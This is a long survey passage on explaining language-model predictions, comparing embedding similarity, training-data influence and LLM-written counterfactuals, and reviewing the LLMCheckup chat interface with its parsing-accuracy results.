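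In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved that training some linear models doesn't produce a unique set of cosine similarities between embeddings. In other linear models, the cosine similarities depend on the regularization, the penalty that keeps a model's weights small. Deep networks combine several kinds of regularization, so Steck and colleagues warn against using cosine similarity blindly there too.

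Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the proof but blames the training objective. If a model has to give every embedding a length of 1, nobody can stretch one coordinate freely and the ambiguity disappears. Cosine similarity then also has a plain geometric meaning:

$$1-\cos(u,v)=\tfrac{1}{2}\|u-v\|^2,$$

so ranking by cosine and ranking by ordinary distance give the same order.

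This is a good defence of sentence encoders trained with unit-length vectors, but a weaker one of a language model's hidden states, which usually feed a dot product without that constraint. Rajani and colleagues reduced the problem by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before measuring distances, which cancels any stretching of single coordinates. In either case, a similarity threshold such as 0.9 can't be carried from one encoder to another.

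### Testing whether neighbours suit the prediction

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested 14 similarity scores against three requirements that they consider minimal. They used two image, two text and two tabular datasets.

The randomization test checks whether the score depends on the model. It ranks the training examples with the trained model and again with a copy whose weights are random. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the score fails. The identical class test requires the top-ranked example to have the class that the model predicted for the input. The identical subclass test uses a model trained on two large classes, made by merging the original classes at random, and checks whether the top-ranked example comes from the same original class as the input.

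| Similarity score | Randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw inputs | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product of last hidden layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of loss gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

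Similarity measured on raw inputs or with a separate sentence encoder would fail the randomization test, because neither comparison uses the model being explained.

The dot product does badly because it grows with vector length. If the vector for "a dull film" were twice as long, at (1.0, 1.8), its cosine with the input would still be 0.80, but its dot product would rise from 0.81 to 1.62 and exceed the 1.02 of "a good film". Hanawa and colleagues found that a few training examples with extremely long vectors ranked highest for many unrelated inputs. Influence functions have the same form and share this weakness.

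The best score compares loss gradients, the directions in which the model's weights would have to move to fit each example better. Hanawa and colleagues recommend it, and for a linear classifier they show why it does so well:

$$\cos(g,g')=\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x').$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, $x$ is the input vector, and $r$ is the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. For the new input, $r$ uses the model's own prediction in place of the correct answer. With two classes, $\cos(r,r')$ is +1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. In the film example, "a good film" would score −0.99 and "a dull film" +0.80, which reverses the original ranking.

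So the score of 0.996 is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation already includes the label. The identical class test also tests plausibility. Hanawa and colleagues argue that an explanation like "negative, because a similar review was positive" makes people stop trusting a model, even if the prediction is right. That concern is fair for a product, but someone looking for errors would want to know that an almost identical text has the opposite label, and gradient cosine ranks that text last.

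### Similarity is not influence

A close neighbour may not have been in the training data. *DataDignity* (2026) avoids this problem by first training each model on a set of fabricated articles, so that a search for the source of an answer covers only documents the model was trained on. Even a neighbour from the training data may have had no effect on the prediction. If the data contained fifty copies of "a good film", removing one would barely change the model. A training example that looks nothing like the input may also have affected a weight that the prediction depends on.

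Influence has a definition of its own. For a training example $z_i$ and a test example $z$, it is the change in the loss $\ell$ (the model's error) on $z$ when $z_i$ is missing from training:

$$I(z_i,z)=\ell(z;\hat\theta_{-i})-\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

The weights $\hat\theta$ come from training on everything and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ from training without $z_i$. A large positive value means that the model does worse on $z$ without that example. Measuring this directly takes one retraining per example, which nobody can afford for a large model. Influence functions estimate it, up to a constant factor, from the finished model:

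$$I(z_i,z)\approx \nabla\ell(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i).$$

Training on $z_i$ moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss on $z_i$. If the same direction also reduces the loss on $z$, the example helped. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss and corrects for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each weight. Methods that need less compute leave out $H$ and compare only the gradients. All of these methods are approximate forms of training-data attribution. The definition also handles duplicates poorly. If the data contains fifty copies of an example, each copy has almost no influence, although together they may account for everything the model learned about the phrase.

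*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* distinguishes similarity from training influence and does not claim that its similarity search shows influence. Other systems make this distinction less clear. For example, *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* calls a nearest-neighbour search "Influence Tracing".

Some evidence suggests that neighbours in hidden states matter to training. Rajani and colleagues trained BERT on 1,666 sentence pairs to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They removed the 10% of examples that appeared most often as neighbours and trained the model again. Performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing the same number at random. Because the experiment measured overall performance, it does not show whether the neighbours of a particular input decided its prediction.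 The examples that appeared most often as neighbours may also be typical ones that any model needs.

### Comparisons on language models

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests similarity and influence methods on tasks where the relevant training examples are known. One task is to trace a fact to its source in the training data. Earlier benchmarks of this task favoured similarity methods because the source usually shares words with the question. To avoid this, the researchers planted false facts, for instance by consistently replacing Microsoft with Google in some of the training examples. They took questions to which the model reliably gave the planted answer and counted how many of the relevant training examples each method ranked in its top 50.

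| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BM25) | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |

Jiao and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that attribution consistently beats similarity here. Gradient cosine has a clear lead over similarity on the smallest model but none on the largest, where two other gradient methods scored only 0.226 and 0.491.

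Another task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations, given a handful of known unsafe ones. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, hidden-state similarity scored 0.989, where 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one. The researchers then added conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. These resemble the unsafe examples in topic and style but are harmless, which is the "not a good film" problem on a larger scale. The score for hidden-state similarity fell to 0.585. Gradient methods dropped as well, while a classifier built to detect unsafe text barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817.

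The most direct evidence comes from retraining. Jiao and colleagues compared hidden-state similarity with LESS, a gradient method that accounts for how the optimizer scales each update. They removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe, in the version without refusals, then retrained the models and had GPT-4o judge their answers to harmful requests. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, removing the examples ranked by LESS left a safer model than removing those ranked by similarity.

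On the largest model and one of the datasets, similarity was much better than LESS at spotting the unsafe examples, scoring 0.980 against 0.767. Yet after the examples flagged using similarity were removed, the retrained model gave fully harmful answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 55.3% after removing those flagged using LESS and 60.0% after removing nothing. The averages cover repeated answers, not repeated training, so chance may explain part of this odd gap. Still, nine results point in the same direction, which suggests that the examples most similar to the bad ones are not always those that contributed most to the model's bad behavior.

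Schoenegger and Roth compared how gradient methods and external embeddings rank documents, and found negligible rank correlation between them across models and tasks. They advise against using one kind of method as a stand-in for another, even to narrow down a list before a calculation that needs more compute. Their study measures only agreement, so it can't show which ranking is closer to true influence.

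The difference in computing time depends on the method. Rajani and colleagues report that their search was about 300 times faster than influence functions on a small dataset. In one experiment by Jiao and colleagues, scoring by hidden-state similarity took close to 4 hours on a single graphics processor, while scoring by gradient similarity took close to 9.

### Label errors, artefacts and unfamiliar inputs

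Similarity search is most convincing as a way to inspect data, because this use doesn't require claiming that a neighbour caused a prediction. For example, it can help find wrong labels. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of their 1,666 training pairs. They then ran BERT on separate examples and flagged the nearest training pair whenever its label differed from BERT's prediction. Of the flagged pairs, 84% were mislabelled, and the method found 73% of all the errors. Finding as many with the usual alternative, which is to check the examples with the highest training loss first, meant going through about 65% of the data.

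Neighbours can also expose an artefact, a pattern in the data that lets a model get the right answer for the wrong reason. BERT wrongly predicted that "A man's feet are not touching the ground" contradicts a sentence about a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air. The four nearest training examples all mentioned colours and were labelled "contradiction". This suggested that the model had learned to associate colours with contradiction, and LIME confirmed that colour words had a large effect on the prediction.

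Rajani and colleagues then trained BERT on a larger dataset that included counterfactuals written by people, and it got this example right. But its neighbours revealed a new artefact. The word "not" now appeared in about 60% of the training examples, up from 37%, and BERT had begun to treat it as a sign of contradiction. Accuracy on true statements containing a negation fell by 10%. A reader could see the pattern in the neighbours but not in any single heatmap, and feature attribution then checked that the model used it. Without that check, the reader might have seen a pattern that played no part in the model's predictions.

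A search can also show that the collection contains nothing like the input. If the best match is poor, the input may be unlike the cases the model learned from, and the prediction deserves less trust. Cosines have no fixed scale, so a match counts as poor only in comparison with the best matches that ordinary inputs get in the same space. This use is sensible but has less evidence than the other two, since Rajani and colleagues mention detecting a mismatch between training and test data only as future work.

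## Does a counterfactual written by a language model flip the prediction?

Stored reviews rarely include one that differs from the input by a single word, but a language model can write one on request. Prompting can't guarantee a true counterfactual, which is the closest input with a different prediction. The edit may leave the prediction unchanged, or it may change far more of the text than necessary.

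### Predict, edit, classify again

To check whether a counterfactual flips the prediction, researchers first have the model being explained classify the original text. They then ask it to edit the text as little as possible so that the label would change. Finally, they have it classify the edited text in a fresh context that contains neither the original text nor the earlier answer.

Older systems used a separate model to write the edits, such as Polyjuice (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021). Madsen and colleagues instead had the model being explained write them. They asked it for "as few edits as possible" and told it not to explain its changes, because the final classification can be used to test an edit but not an explanation of it.

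Kalyvas and colleagues adapted this test, which doesn't require the first answer to be right. In one of their illustrations, the model wrongly answers that "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" follows from "An animal is running outside". The edit changes the animal to a cat, and the model now answers no. The counterfactual succeeds even though the first answer was wrong, and it is useful to somebody looking for errors.

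Over $N$ inputs, the flip rate is

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x'_i)\neq f(x_i)\bigr],$$

where $x'_i$ is the edited version of $x_i$, and the bracket counts 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. Closeness measures how much of the original survives:

$$\text{closeness}(x,x')=1-\frac{\text{editdistance}(x,x')}{\max(|x|,|x'|)}.$$

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other.

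In "not a good film", deleting "not" and changing "good" to "bad" both flip the invented model's prediction. Each edit changes one of the four words, so both have a closeness of 0.75. If we count characters instead, the replacement changes 3 of 15, for a closeness of 0.80, and the deletion removes 4, including a space, for a closeness of 0.73. Both edits correctly explain the same prediction, although one highlights "not" and the other highlights "good".

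An edit can also flip the label but explain very little. Kalyvas and colleagues illustrate their prompt with the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience", which the model rewrites as "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The rewrite takes seven word changes (a closeness of 0.36), and a reader can't tell which of them mattered.

### Whose prediction does the edit explain?

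The same edited text can be a counterfactual for one model and not for another. Suppose a second sentiment model ignores the word "not" and therefore calls "not a good film" positive. Deleting "not" flips the first model's prediction but leaves the second model's unchanged. An editor who relies on ordinary English would not expect the second result. To write a counterfactual for the second model, the editor has to know that it ignores "not".

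Most sentiment models respond to "not", so knowing ordinary English is usually enough to flip the prediction. A high flip rate on film reviews is therefore weak evidence that a model used any knowledge of itself. The model may not even be asked to use such knowledge. In the baseline condition of Kalyvas and colleagues, the label is described as the output of "the classifier", and the model is never told that it is that classifier.

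Testing every edit on several other models as well would be one way to separate the two abilities. If the edits flip those models' predictions just as often, they reflect the task more than the explained model. The study includes no such comparison, so its flip rates show how often the edits worked on the explained model but not why the model chose them.

### Larger models produce more successful edits

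Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with about 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models labelled film reviews and, in a second task from a dataset called e-SNLI, decided whether a statement follows from a paragraph. The researchers turned off random sampling. In the baseline condition, they asked for the edit in a separate conversation from the original classification.

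| Model | Flip rate, reviews | Flip rate, e-SNLI | Closeness, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 3% | 22% | 0.504 |
| LLaMA 3B | 44% | 21% | 0.752 |
| LLaMA 8B | 80% | 65% | 0.700 |
| LLaMA 70B | 82% | 87% | 0.883 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% | 0.609 |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 55% | 0.802 |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% | 0.728 |
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 84% | 0.805 |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 95% | 0.742 |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% | 0.780 |

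Across all models, tasks and prompts, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87. In a regression that controlled for task, model family and prompt, each doubling in model size was associated with a flip rate about 12 percentage points higher. Kalyvas and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive because the same models and datasets recur across the settings.

The 12-point average includes gains that shrink as the models get larger. On the reviews, LLaMA gained 77 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters, but only 2.5 points between 8 and 70 billion. Between 32 and 72 billion, Qwen gained 2 points on the reviews and lost 1 point on e-SNLI. Flip rates can't exceed 100%, so the gains must level off eventually, and on these tasks they seem to do so within the range of model sizes studied.

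A flip rate can be low even when the edits are good. A small model that labels nearly every review positive would fail the test even with a perfect edit, because its second answer would match its first. But a model whose answers change erratically with the wording could flip on about half of all edits, however poor they were. The smallest Qwen's 53% on e-SNLI is hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how often random edits flip the answer.

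Larger models had higher flip rates without rewriting more of the text. Model size had a weak positive correlation with closeness to the original (0.32) and a weaker one with semantic similarity (0.16), measured as the cosine between the two texts' embeddings from a helper encoder. On the reviews, LLaMA 70B's edits had an average cosine of 0.974 with the originals, even though most of them reversed the verdict. A sentence encoder can give "a good film" and "not a good film" similar embeddings, so a high cosine here is weak evidence that the meaning survived.

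Kalyvas and colleagues observe that changing a review's sentiment often takes only a few new sentiment words, while changing whether one statement follows from another often means changing the people, objects or actions in it. Semantic similarity therefore rose with model size on the reviews but not in the same way on e-SNLI.

Their third measure compares the edits with passages that human annotators had marked as the reasons for a label. They call it Evidence-Supported Modification Precision, or ESMP:

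$$\text{ESMP}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

Here $TP$ counts the edits inside the marked passages and $FP$ counts those outside. If annotators marked "not" and "good" in the film review, deleting "not" would score 1. Rewriting the review as "a good movie" would score 0.5, because it also changes "film" to "movie", which is outside the marked passages.

ESMP had a correlation of 0.78 with model size and rose by about 3 points with each doubling in size. Averaged over the prompts, the largest models scored between 0.50 and 0.59, so even their edits fell outside the marked evidence more than 40% of the time. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions, but ESMP can't establish this because it compares the edits with what people consider important. BERT, for example, treats colour words as signs of contradiction. An edit that exposed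 this by changing a colour could be perfectly faithful and still score zero.

The prompt mattered too, though less than size. In the chat-history condition, the model received the editing request in the same conversation in which it had classified the text. This condition had the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 settings. It beat the baseline in 16 of the 20, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, and Qwen 72B's flip rate on the reviews fell from 94% to 85%. In another condition, the model first had to list the decisive words. This usually brought the edits closer to the original but didn't reliably raise the flip rate.

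### Finding the smallest edit that works

Closeness compares an edit with the original text, so it can't show whether a smaller edit would also have worked. An edit with a closeness of 0.9 changes a tenth of a long review, when changing one word might have been enough. Measuring minimality properly requires finding the smallest edit that flips the prediction, but there are too many possible edits to free text to try them all.

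Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this by using inputs with a limited number of possible values. In one task, a model reads a description of a house and decides whether it costs more than $1.5 million. The description gives only the area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, which allows 1,600 combinations. Each model classified all 1,600, so the researchers could look up whether a proposed edit flipped the prediction and which successful edit was the smallest. The other two tasks were to predict income from age and education, and heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

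They measured the size of an edit with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each of the $p$ features by that feature's range and takes the average:

$$d(z,z')=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k-z'_k|}{\max(z_k)-\min(z_k)}.$$

Bedrooms range from 1 to 5, so adding one moves a house a quarter of the range, which becomes a distance of 0.0625 when averaged over the four features. On this scale, an extra bedroom is as big a change as almost 2,400 extra square feet. The excess distance is the distance to the model's edit minus the distance to the smallest successful edit. Zero means the model found the smallest successful edit, and 1 would be a jump from one extreme of the dataset to the other.

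Mayne and colleagues used two prompts. In the unconstrained prompt, they asked the model for revised data that would have led it to the other answer. In the minimal prompt, they asked for the smallest such change, one that would fall "just the other side of your internal decision boundary", and explained how to calculate the distance. The results for house prices follow, with the excess distance averaged over successful edits only.

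| Model | Flip rate, unconstrained | Excess distance | Flip rate, minimal | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 0.32 | 15% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92% | 0.35 | 13% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 78% | 0.30 | 21% | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.37 | 18% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.38 | 19% | 0.05 |
| o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |

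With the unconstrained prompt, the models flipped their predictions by changing the input much more than necessary. When o3 had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest one possible in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Almost anyone would expect that house to be expensive, so the edit doesn't show the point at which o3's prediction changes.

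With the minimal prompt, the models' edits usually failed to flip the prediction. Across the three tasks, flip rates ranged from 78% to 100% with the unconstrained prompt and from 10% to 67% with the minimal one. The models found the smallest edit that would flip the prediction 2.9% of the time with the unconstrained prompt and 14.9% of the time with the minimal one, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

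The low excess distances in the last column make the model's edits look better than they are. A small edit can flip the prediction only if the house was already close to the decision boundary, and the average leaves out the edits that were too small to flip it.

The two kinds of failure have different consequences. Mayne and colleagues imagine a doctor who asks a model what would have to change for it to rate a patient's risk of heart disease as low. The model's counterfactual lowers the patient's systolic blood pressure from 135 to 110. If that edit doesn't flip the prediction, the doctor has a false belief about the model and may base a treatment on it. An edit that lowers every value to its minimum would flip the prediction, but the doctor would learn almost nothing from it.

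### Why the models miss the boundary

Rewording the prompt did not remove the trade-off between flipping the prediction and keeping the edit minimal. Mayne and colleagues tried twenty rewordings of each prompt with Llama 3.3 70B, and none led to edits that did both. The trade-off also remained with three other distance measures, and with random sampling in place of the model's most likely answer.

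If small changes in wording moved the model's boundary between high and low incomes, no edit could reliably land just beyond it. Mayne and colleagues tested this with 50 versions of the income question. Llama's predictions changed with the wording only in a narrow band, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under all 50 versions.

Poor arithmetic explains at most some of the failures. When the models were asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, the three reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time and the others 58% to 72%. Yet o3, which made no mistakes on this task, flipped only 40% of its house-price predictions with the minimal prompt.

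The more likely cause is that the models don't predict how they would answer the edited question. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces. The model compared candidate edits and calculated distances, but it often referred to the boundary of an external model it couldn't inspect, and it never tried to predict its own answer. They then explicitly instructed it to imagine receiving each edited house in a new conversation, predict its answer and revise the edit accordingly. It followed these instructions, but its flip rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and its edits became slightly less minimal.

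Mayne and colleagues suggest that training does little to teach models to predict their own answers, because pretraining rewards knowledge of the outside world and later training doesn't reward a model for predicting what it would say in another conversation. This hypothesis is reasonable, but their experiments don't test it or show whether models could learn to do better. The task is also hard because a model has to write an input just past its decision boundary without testing any candidates on itself, whereas an ordinary search program could run the model on hundreds.

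### Why the studies disagree

When asked for a minimal edit, large models flip more than 80% of their predictions on film reviews but between 10% and 40% on house prices. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found results closer to those on house prices. They tested models of several families and sizes on a range of datasets, and the models sometimes struggled to write a counterfactual at all. When they did write one, their predictions often disagreed with it.

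Mayne and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that models typically do flip their predictions. Both descriptions could be accurate if results vary enough between models and datasets, but a single overall verdict is of little use.

The disagreement comes partly from differences in what the editor has to know. People largely agree on which words make a review positive, so a model can write a successful edit from general knowledge. But the age at which a given model starts to predict an income above $50,000 for someone with an associate's degree is specific to that model, and finding it requires either self-knowledge or repeated trials.

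Words also move a prediction in larger steps than numbers do. In the invented example, the smallest possible edits take the score from −2 to +1 or +2, so changing one sentiment word is unlikely to leave it just short of the boundary at zero. When house sizes change in steps of 500 square feet, many edits can stop short. Mayne and colleagues expect models that fail on inputs with two to four features to struggle with more complex inputs too. This seems right for finding the smallest edit, but flipping the prediction may well be easier in ordinary text.

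Both studies ask for "minimal" changes, but Kalyvas and colleagues request a small edit to the words crucial for the classification, while Mayne and colleagues request a point at the very edge of the boundary on a defined scale. The stricter request makes it easy for the model to change too little. Under the looser one, a model can change more than necessary without penalty, because measuring how close the edit is to the original doesn't show whether a smaller edit would have worked. The film-review results therefore don't show that large models avoid the trade-off.

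The results on model size also appear to conflict. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success, while Kalyvas and colleagues found a strong relationship between size and success. These findings may be compatible, because the smallest model of known size in the house-price study has 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement on film reviews occurred among models smaller than that.

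Conversation history is a less likely explanation. Mayne and colleagues also asked for the edit in the same conversation as the original prediction, much like the chat-history condition that usually helped on reviews and e-SNLI, but flip rates still fell sharply with the minimal prompt. History matters more in the final classification, where Mayne and colleagues follow Dehghanighobadi and colleagues in requiring a fresh context.

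These flip rates may not hold for current models. The newest models in the house-price study, o3 and GPT-4.1, date from April 2025, and the LLaMA and Qwen models are older. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models in 2026, including GPT-5.2, and found that self-explanations help an observer predict a model's answers, but they did not measure flip rates.

### Checking edits and trying again

Counterfactuals that fail to flip the prediction do little harm if they are filtered out before anyone sees them. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl et al. (2025) have the model write several candidates with high randomness, then run the model on each one and keep those that change the prediction. They also give a formula to estimate how many tries this takes. In their experiments, the method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

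The arithmetic is encouraging if the attempts are independent. With a flip rate of $p$ per attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At a flip rate of 20%, 14 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one flip. But attempts on the same input are not independent. If the language model underestimates how far a house is from the decision boundary, it may make the same edit each time, and that edit will be too small.

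Feedback can help a language model write a counterfactual that flips the prediction. In *iFlip* (2026), a language model revises its edit over several rounds, using information such as how confident the model being explained is in its current prediction. Falling confidence would show that an edit is going in the right direction even before the label changes. The method balanced flip rate and minimality better than three existing methods. Its results also depended on choosing a suitable number of rounds and on stopping early.

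If running the explained model on the edited text confirms that the prediction flips, the edit is evidence of how that model behaves, even if the editor did not understand the model. A helper model could therefore write the edit just as well. The edit need not be the smallest one that works, but a user can shrink it by restoring the original words one at a time and rerunning the model after each. In the rewritten film review, for example, putting "predictable" back in place of "enjoyable" would show whether the new label depends on that change.

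## How does one system offer all three tools?

LLMCheckup offers heatmaps, lists of similar examples and counterfactuals in one chat window, whereas these usually come from three separate programs. Wang and colleagues built it because practitioners often don't know which explanation methods are available or how to interpret the results. They demonstrated it on checking claims about COVID-19 against evidence and on answering common-sense questions with five possible answers each.

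The explained model does much of the work itself. Besides making the predictions, it interprets the user's requests and writes some of the explanations.

### From a question to an answer

When a user types a question, the model translates it into a short query in a format similar to SQL, a language for searching databases. For example, "What are the feature attributions for ID 42 based on the integrated gradients?" becomes `filter id 42 and nlpattribute integrated_gradient`. The first half selects example 42 from the dataset, and the second half names an operation and a method. A program then runs the operation and inserts the result into a prewritten template to form the reply.

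If the film review "not a good film" were example 12 in a dataset, requests for the three tools would look roughly like this:

| Question | Query | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Which words mattered most in review 12? | `filter id 12 and nlpattribute` | feature attribution |
| Which reviews are similar to it? | `filter id 12 and similarity` | similarity search |
| How would you flip the prediction for it? | `filter id 12 and cfe` | counterfactual |

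LLMCheckup has 21 operations. Most of the others provide background, such as the dataset's labels or a count of the model's mistakes.

The model chooses which operation to run, but ordinary code calculates the attribution and similarity scores, so the model cannot make them up. It can still choose the wrong operation or example, and the user then gets a correct answer to a different question. In the sample dialogues, the reply repeats the example's number and the attribution method, so an attentive user can notice the mistake.

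### The tools inside LLMCheckup

LLMCheckup uses the Inseq library for feature attribution. The user can choose attention, LIME, integrated gradients or input × gradient, which multiplies each input vector by its gradient. This choice is hard for a beginner because the same word can count for a prediction under one method and against it under another.

In one sample dialogue, the question is why some players knelt to pray before a game, and the model answers that they "were religious". The ten tokens with the most attention include "religious" and "pray", but also "Prediction:" and "Choice:", which are only part of the prompt's layout. Nguyen found the same problem with chat-formatting tokens. The heatmap shows the attention weights accurately, but a user may wonder how to interpret it.

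LLMCheckup finds similar examples by comparing sentence embeddings with cosine similarity. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues classify tools as white-box if they are "gradient-based or embedding-related", so even embeddings from a helper model count as white-box.

Wang and colleagues don't name the encoder for this search, but it is probably separate from the model being explained. They cite the work that introduced Sentence-BERT, a type of sentence encoder, and they use an encoder of this type elsewhere in the system to match queries to operations. An earlier system by some of the same researchers also used a separate encoder for its similarity search. If LLMCheckup does too, its list of similar examples provides no information about the explained model.

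The system generates counterfactuals by prompting the model with a few hand-written demonstrations. To test a counterfactual, the user has to enter the edited text as a custom input and ask for a new prediction.

### Suggested follow-up questions

LLMCheckup connects its tools by sorting its operations into groups and suggesting related ones for the user to try next. Feature attribution is in the same group as rationales, which are free-text explanations that the model writes, so when a user asks for the most important tokens, the system offers to show a rationale. It also tracks earlier operations to avoid repeating suggestions.

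Attribution, similarity search and counterfactuals belong to three different groups, so if the system only made suggestions from within a group, it would never lead a user from one of these tools to another. Its suggestions don't always stay within a group, however. In one screenshot, the system describes data augmentation, which means rewriting an example without changing its answer, and then offers to explain rationales, which belong to another group.

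A follow-up applies another tool to the same example but, unlike FitCF, doesn't use the first tool's result. The user therefore has to compare the heatmap and the counterfactual as separate pieces of evidence.

### How often the model understands the request

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of turning questions into queries. One of them, guided decoding, restricts the model's output to queries that follow a fixed grammar. It shows the model 20 worked examples, chosen because their embeddings are close to that of the user's question. Its weakness is that the 20 examples might not include the operation the user wants.

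Multi-prompt parsing uses two prompts. The first lists all the operations in a simplified form, and the model picks one. The second gives two to seven worked examples of that operation, and the model fills in details such as the number of the example the user is asking about. Because no grammar restricts the output, the system has to check it afterwards. If the output contains an operation that doesn't exist, the system uses embeddings to find the closest real one. It also deletes any example number that the user didn't mention.

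The test set had 119 questions, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole query matched. Wang and colleagues ran multi-prompt parsing with two limits on the length of the model's output.

| Model | Guided decoding | Multi-prompt, 10 tokens | Multi-prompt, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 47.41% | 64.15% | 64.15% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 51.72% | 75.91% | 63.03% |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.71% | 74.79% | 82.35% |
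| Mistral 7B | 55.88% | 84.87% | 71.43% |
| Stable Beluga 2 70B | 67.23% | 88.24% | 86.55% |

A baseline that matched questions by semantic similarity got 42.24%. That matches 49 correct out of 116, but no whole number out of 119, so the methods may not all have been tested on the same questions.

The paper's main comparison uses whichever token limit worked better for each model, which makes multi-prompt parsing look somewhat better than it would with a limit fixed in advance. Even with the worse limit, multi-prompt parsing beats guided decoding for all five models. For Falcon and Pythia, some of this advantage may come from an extra step that extracts the example's number from the question, because these models were bad at finding it.

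The differences between the best models are small. Stable Beluga 2 has ten times as many parameters as Mistral but got only four more questions right. A compressed version of Llama 2 even scored higher than the full version, 87.40% to 82.35%, which suggests that gaps of a few points on this test don't mean much.

With an accuracy of 88.24%, the system got 14 of the 119 requests wrong. An error is tolerable if the user notices it and asks again, but not if the user draws a conclusion about review 12 from the heatmap for review 21.

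*CoXQL* (2024) introduces a larger set of 31 intents for testing this step and compares seven language models. Adding template checks to multi-prompt parsing made it considerably more accurate, and it then beat guided decoding. The models still had difficulty with requests that specify several details. Requests for feature attribution often do, since a user may name an example, a method and the number of tokens to show.

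### What the evaluation left out

Wang and colleagues tested only request parsing and data augmentation. They did not measure whether the attributions were faithful, whether the similar examples were relevant or how often the counterfactuals flipped the prediction. They left user studies for later, describing their initial focus as engineering. The results therefore show that people can request the three tools by chatting, but do not show that the answers are good.

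The data augmentation test provides some indirect evidence about counterfactuals. The model being explained rewrote examples in ways that were supposed to preserve its answer, and Wang and colleagues counted how often they did. On the common-sense questions, Llama 2 and Mistral kept their answer only half the time, while Stable Beluga 2 always did. On the COVID-19 claims, the two smaller models kept it about two-thirds of the time.

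If a rewrite meant to preserve meaning changes half of a model's answers, a flipped prediction is weak evidence that the edit replaced an important word. Some of the rewrites may have changed the meaning by accident, so the figures don't prove that the smaller models were unstable. But with such a model, it is still worth comparing each counterfactual with a few paraphrases before trusting it.

All five models date from 2023, and newer ones would probably parse requests more accurately. *CoXQL* already reports good results for Llama 3 70B. Better parsing wouldn't fix the other gaps, however, because the system can parse a request correctly and still produce a misleading heatmap.

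### The systems that came before

LLMCheckup combines ideas from several earlier systems. LIT, the Language Interpretability Tool from 2020, has a graphical interface for analyzing a model's behaviour across whole datasets. TalkToModel, from 2023, lets users ask questions in ordinary language, but it explains models that work on tables of numbers and categories. It introduced the sequence that LLMCheckup follows, from question to SQL-like query to template, and uses templates to prevent made-up answers. TalkToModel also picks the attribution method that it rates as most faithful, unless the user asks for a particular one, so beginners don't have to choose a method as they do in LLMCheckup.

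*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted this design to text. It explains BERT-type models that answer yes-or-no questions, detect offensive tweets or classify turns in a conversation. It calculates attributions with integrated gradients and finds similar examples with a separate sentence encoder. Feldhus and colleagues describe the similarity search as a substitute for influence functions that requires less computation. This justification is weak because the two kinds of ranking agree poorly in later tests.

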